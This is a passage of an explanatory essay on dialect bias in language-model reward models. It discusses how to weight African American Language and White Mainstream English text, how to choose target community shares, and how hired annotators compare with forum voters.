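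The developer has to compare each chosen text with the altered copies of other texts as well as its own. If training compares a text only with its own altered copy, it never determines how a and b should score relative to each other, so the base model's preference between them can remain.

The statements also have to be equally accurate in both communities' writing. Suppose 80% are correct in texts with phrase a but only 60% in texts with phrase b. A correct statement then scores 1.39 higher than its incorrect version with a but only 0.41 higher with b, so a correct answer scores 0.98 higher when it uses a. This could happen with AAL if much of the AAL in the corpus is lyrics and advertising.

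Nobody seems to have tried the method on dialect. Changing "red" to "blue" in a caption is easy, but making a paragraph of advice worse without changing its style is harder. A language model asked to do it might also standardize the grammar. The rejected texts would then be in WME more often than the chosen ones, and the reward would learn to favor AAL for no good reason.

Some of these difficulties don't arise when both answers come from the same model, the one being trained. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* used automatic checks to sort a model's own captions into better and worse ones, then retrained the reward on them. Choosing captions with the new reward reduced invented objects by 5.1 points compared with the original model's captions, although the reward scored lower on every reward benchmark. This method requires an automatic check, which exists for objects in a picture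 but not for tactful advice.

Developers could also pay under-represented writers for new text, with their consent. Training a reward takes relatively little text. Fan and colleagues trained theirs on 11 million tokens, so 5% of the corpus would be 550,000 tokens, or roughly 400,000 words, which 800 people could supply by writing 500 words each. The same share of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would be 750 billion, far more than anyone could commission. Paying writers is realistic for training a reward, but not for changing most of the data its base model was trained on.

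Adding annotated pairs afterwards can change a reward more directly. Each pair could offer the same answer in AAL and WME, with AAL speakers choosing between them. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate one difference in values between two model families. Their pairs did not target that difference, so a smaller, focused set might be enough. The researchers list reweighting and other targeted methods as future work.

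A reward can also take the community's name as an input. In the Reddit experiments of Kumar and colleagues, this improved vote prediction by at most 1.2 points. The gains on DSP were much larger, which suggests that this kind of information helps most when users clearly disagree and the prompt doesn't already reveal what they want.

### Choosing the target

All weights depend on the target shares, and statistics cannot determine what those shares should be. The table applies four targets to the example, assuming that B makes up 15% of all speakers of the language and 30% of the chatbot's expected users.

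| Target share for B | Weight of B's documents | Effective size of 1,000 documents | Likelihood reward on a neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, the corpus as it is | 1 | 1,000 | a by 2.05 |
| 15%, all speakers | 3 | 826 | a by 1.17 |
| 30%, expected users | 6 | 432 | a by 0.41 |
| 50%, equal communities | 10 | 190 | b by 0.34 |

Using all speakers as the target treats people equally, whether or not they write online. It suits a model that many companies will build on, since nobody knows who the users will be. But optimisation can still shrink a minority's proportional share. With this target, phrase b would make up 24% of the uses of either phrase after a neutral prompt. Training on the likelihood reward with a drift penalty of 1 would reduce that to 9%.

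Expected users are the people a chatbot's mistakes will affect, and a company can survey them. They are the most sensible target for a product with a known audience, such as a homework helper for one school district. For a general chatbot, targeting expected users can be circular. If AAL speakers stop using a product because it misunderstands them, their share of users falls, and the next version gives their language even less weight.

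Giving each community equal weight keeps a small group from disappearing just because it is small. But it treats individuals unequally, since each document by a member of B counts 19 times as much as one by a member of A. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into communities. If B's northern and southern members counted as separate communities, B's combined share would rise from one half to two thirds.

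Rewarding the norms of the community that the prompt signals avoids imposing one fixed ranking on everybody. It can serve people who want answers in their own variety, and it comes closest to what an ideal continuation reward already does. But a prompt is weak evidence of what its writer wants. Someone may write in AAL to ask for help with a job application that has to be in WME, while another AAL speaker may type in WME out of habit. A wrong guess can also be insulting. Letting users choose the variety would be safer than inferring it from their grammar.

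There is also a good case for a shared standard variety. Most readers have learned it at school, including many who speak English as a second language. A hospital can check one version of its dosage instructions more easily than six. A chatbot that always uses the standard does not have to guess anyone's race or imitate their speech. Deas and colleagues also cite evidence that African American users prefer chatbots that answer in WME.

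The case against using WME as the standard is that it is much closer to some people's everyday speech than to others', so the others have to adapt. Preferring WME for a chatbot's answers also does not justify misunderstanding questions in AAL, or scoring a wrong WME answer above a correct AAL one. A developer could reasonably make WME the default for answers, let users change it, and still require the reward to judge content equally well in both varieties.

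Values have no default comparable to a standard language variety. People who spell "honour" the same way can disagree about what honour requires, so a developer who chooses a standard variety still has to decide whose opinions the reward should reflect.

### Compared with hired annotators

Annotators are a selected group too. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) give one of the few detailed descriptions. They hired about 40 contractors to help train OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and 19 of them answered a survey. Of those 19, roughly 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a university degree, and two identified as Black.

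These contractors were not representative of the web's writers or of ChatGPT's eventual users. OpenAI also screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and gave the contractors written instructions. Their choices therefore reflect the company's norms as well as their own. Even so, any two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

Forum votes come from many more people than paid annotations do, and no employer tells the voters what to prefer. If 40 annotators share the work equally, each makes 2.5% of the judgements, so one person's habits can matter a lot. But a larger group isn't necessarily more varied. Reddit and the InstructGPT survey both over-represent people with degrees, and the InstructGPT contractors were probably less Western than Reddit's voters.

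Mire and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on annotated or machine-labeled pairs preferred White Mainstream English (WME) in tests on translated answers. Rewards mined from web corpora have not been tested for dialect bias, so neither source has a proven advantage.

An important practical advantage of annotation is that the developer can change who takes part. PRISM, a 2024 dataset led by Hannah Rose Kirk, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded who they were and what they preferred. Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences vary substantially between individuals and between groups. With self-reported labels like these, a developer can calculate weights without guessing anyone's identity, and can hire more people from a group with too few members. A developer training on old Reddit votes cannot ask the voters who they were or recruit the people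 who never joined.
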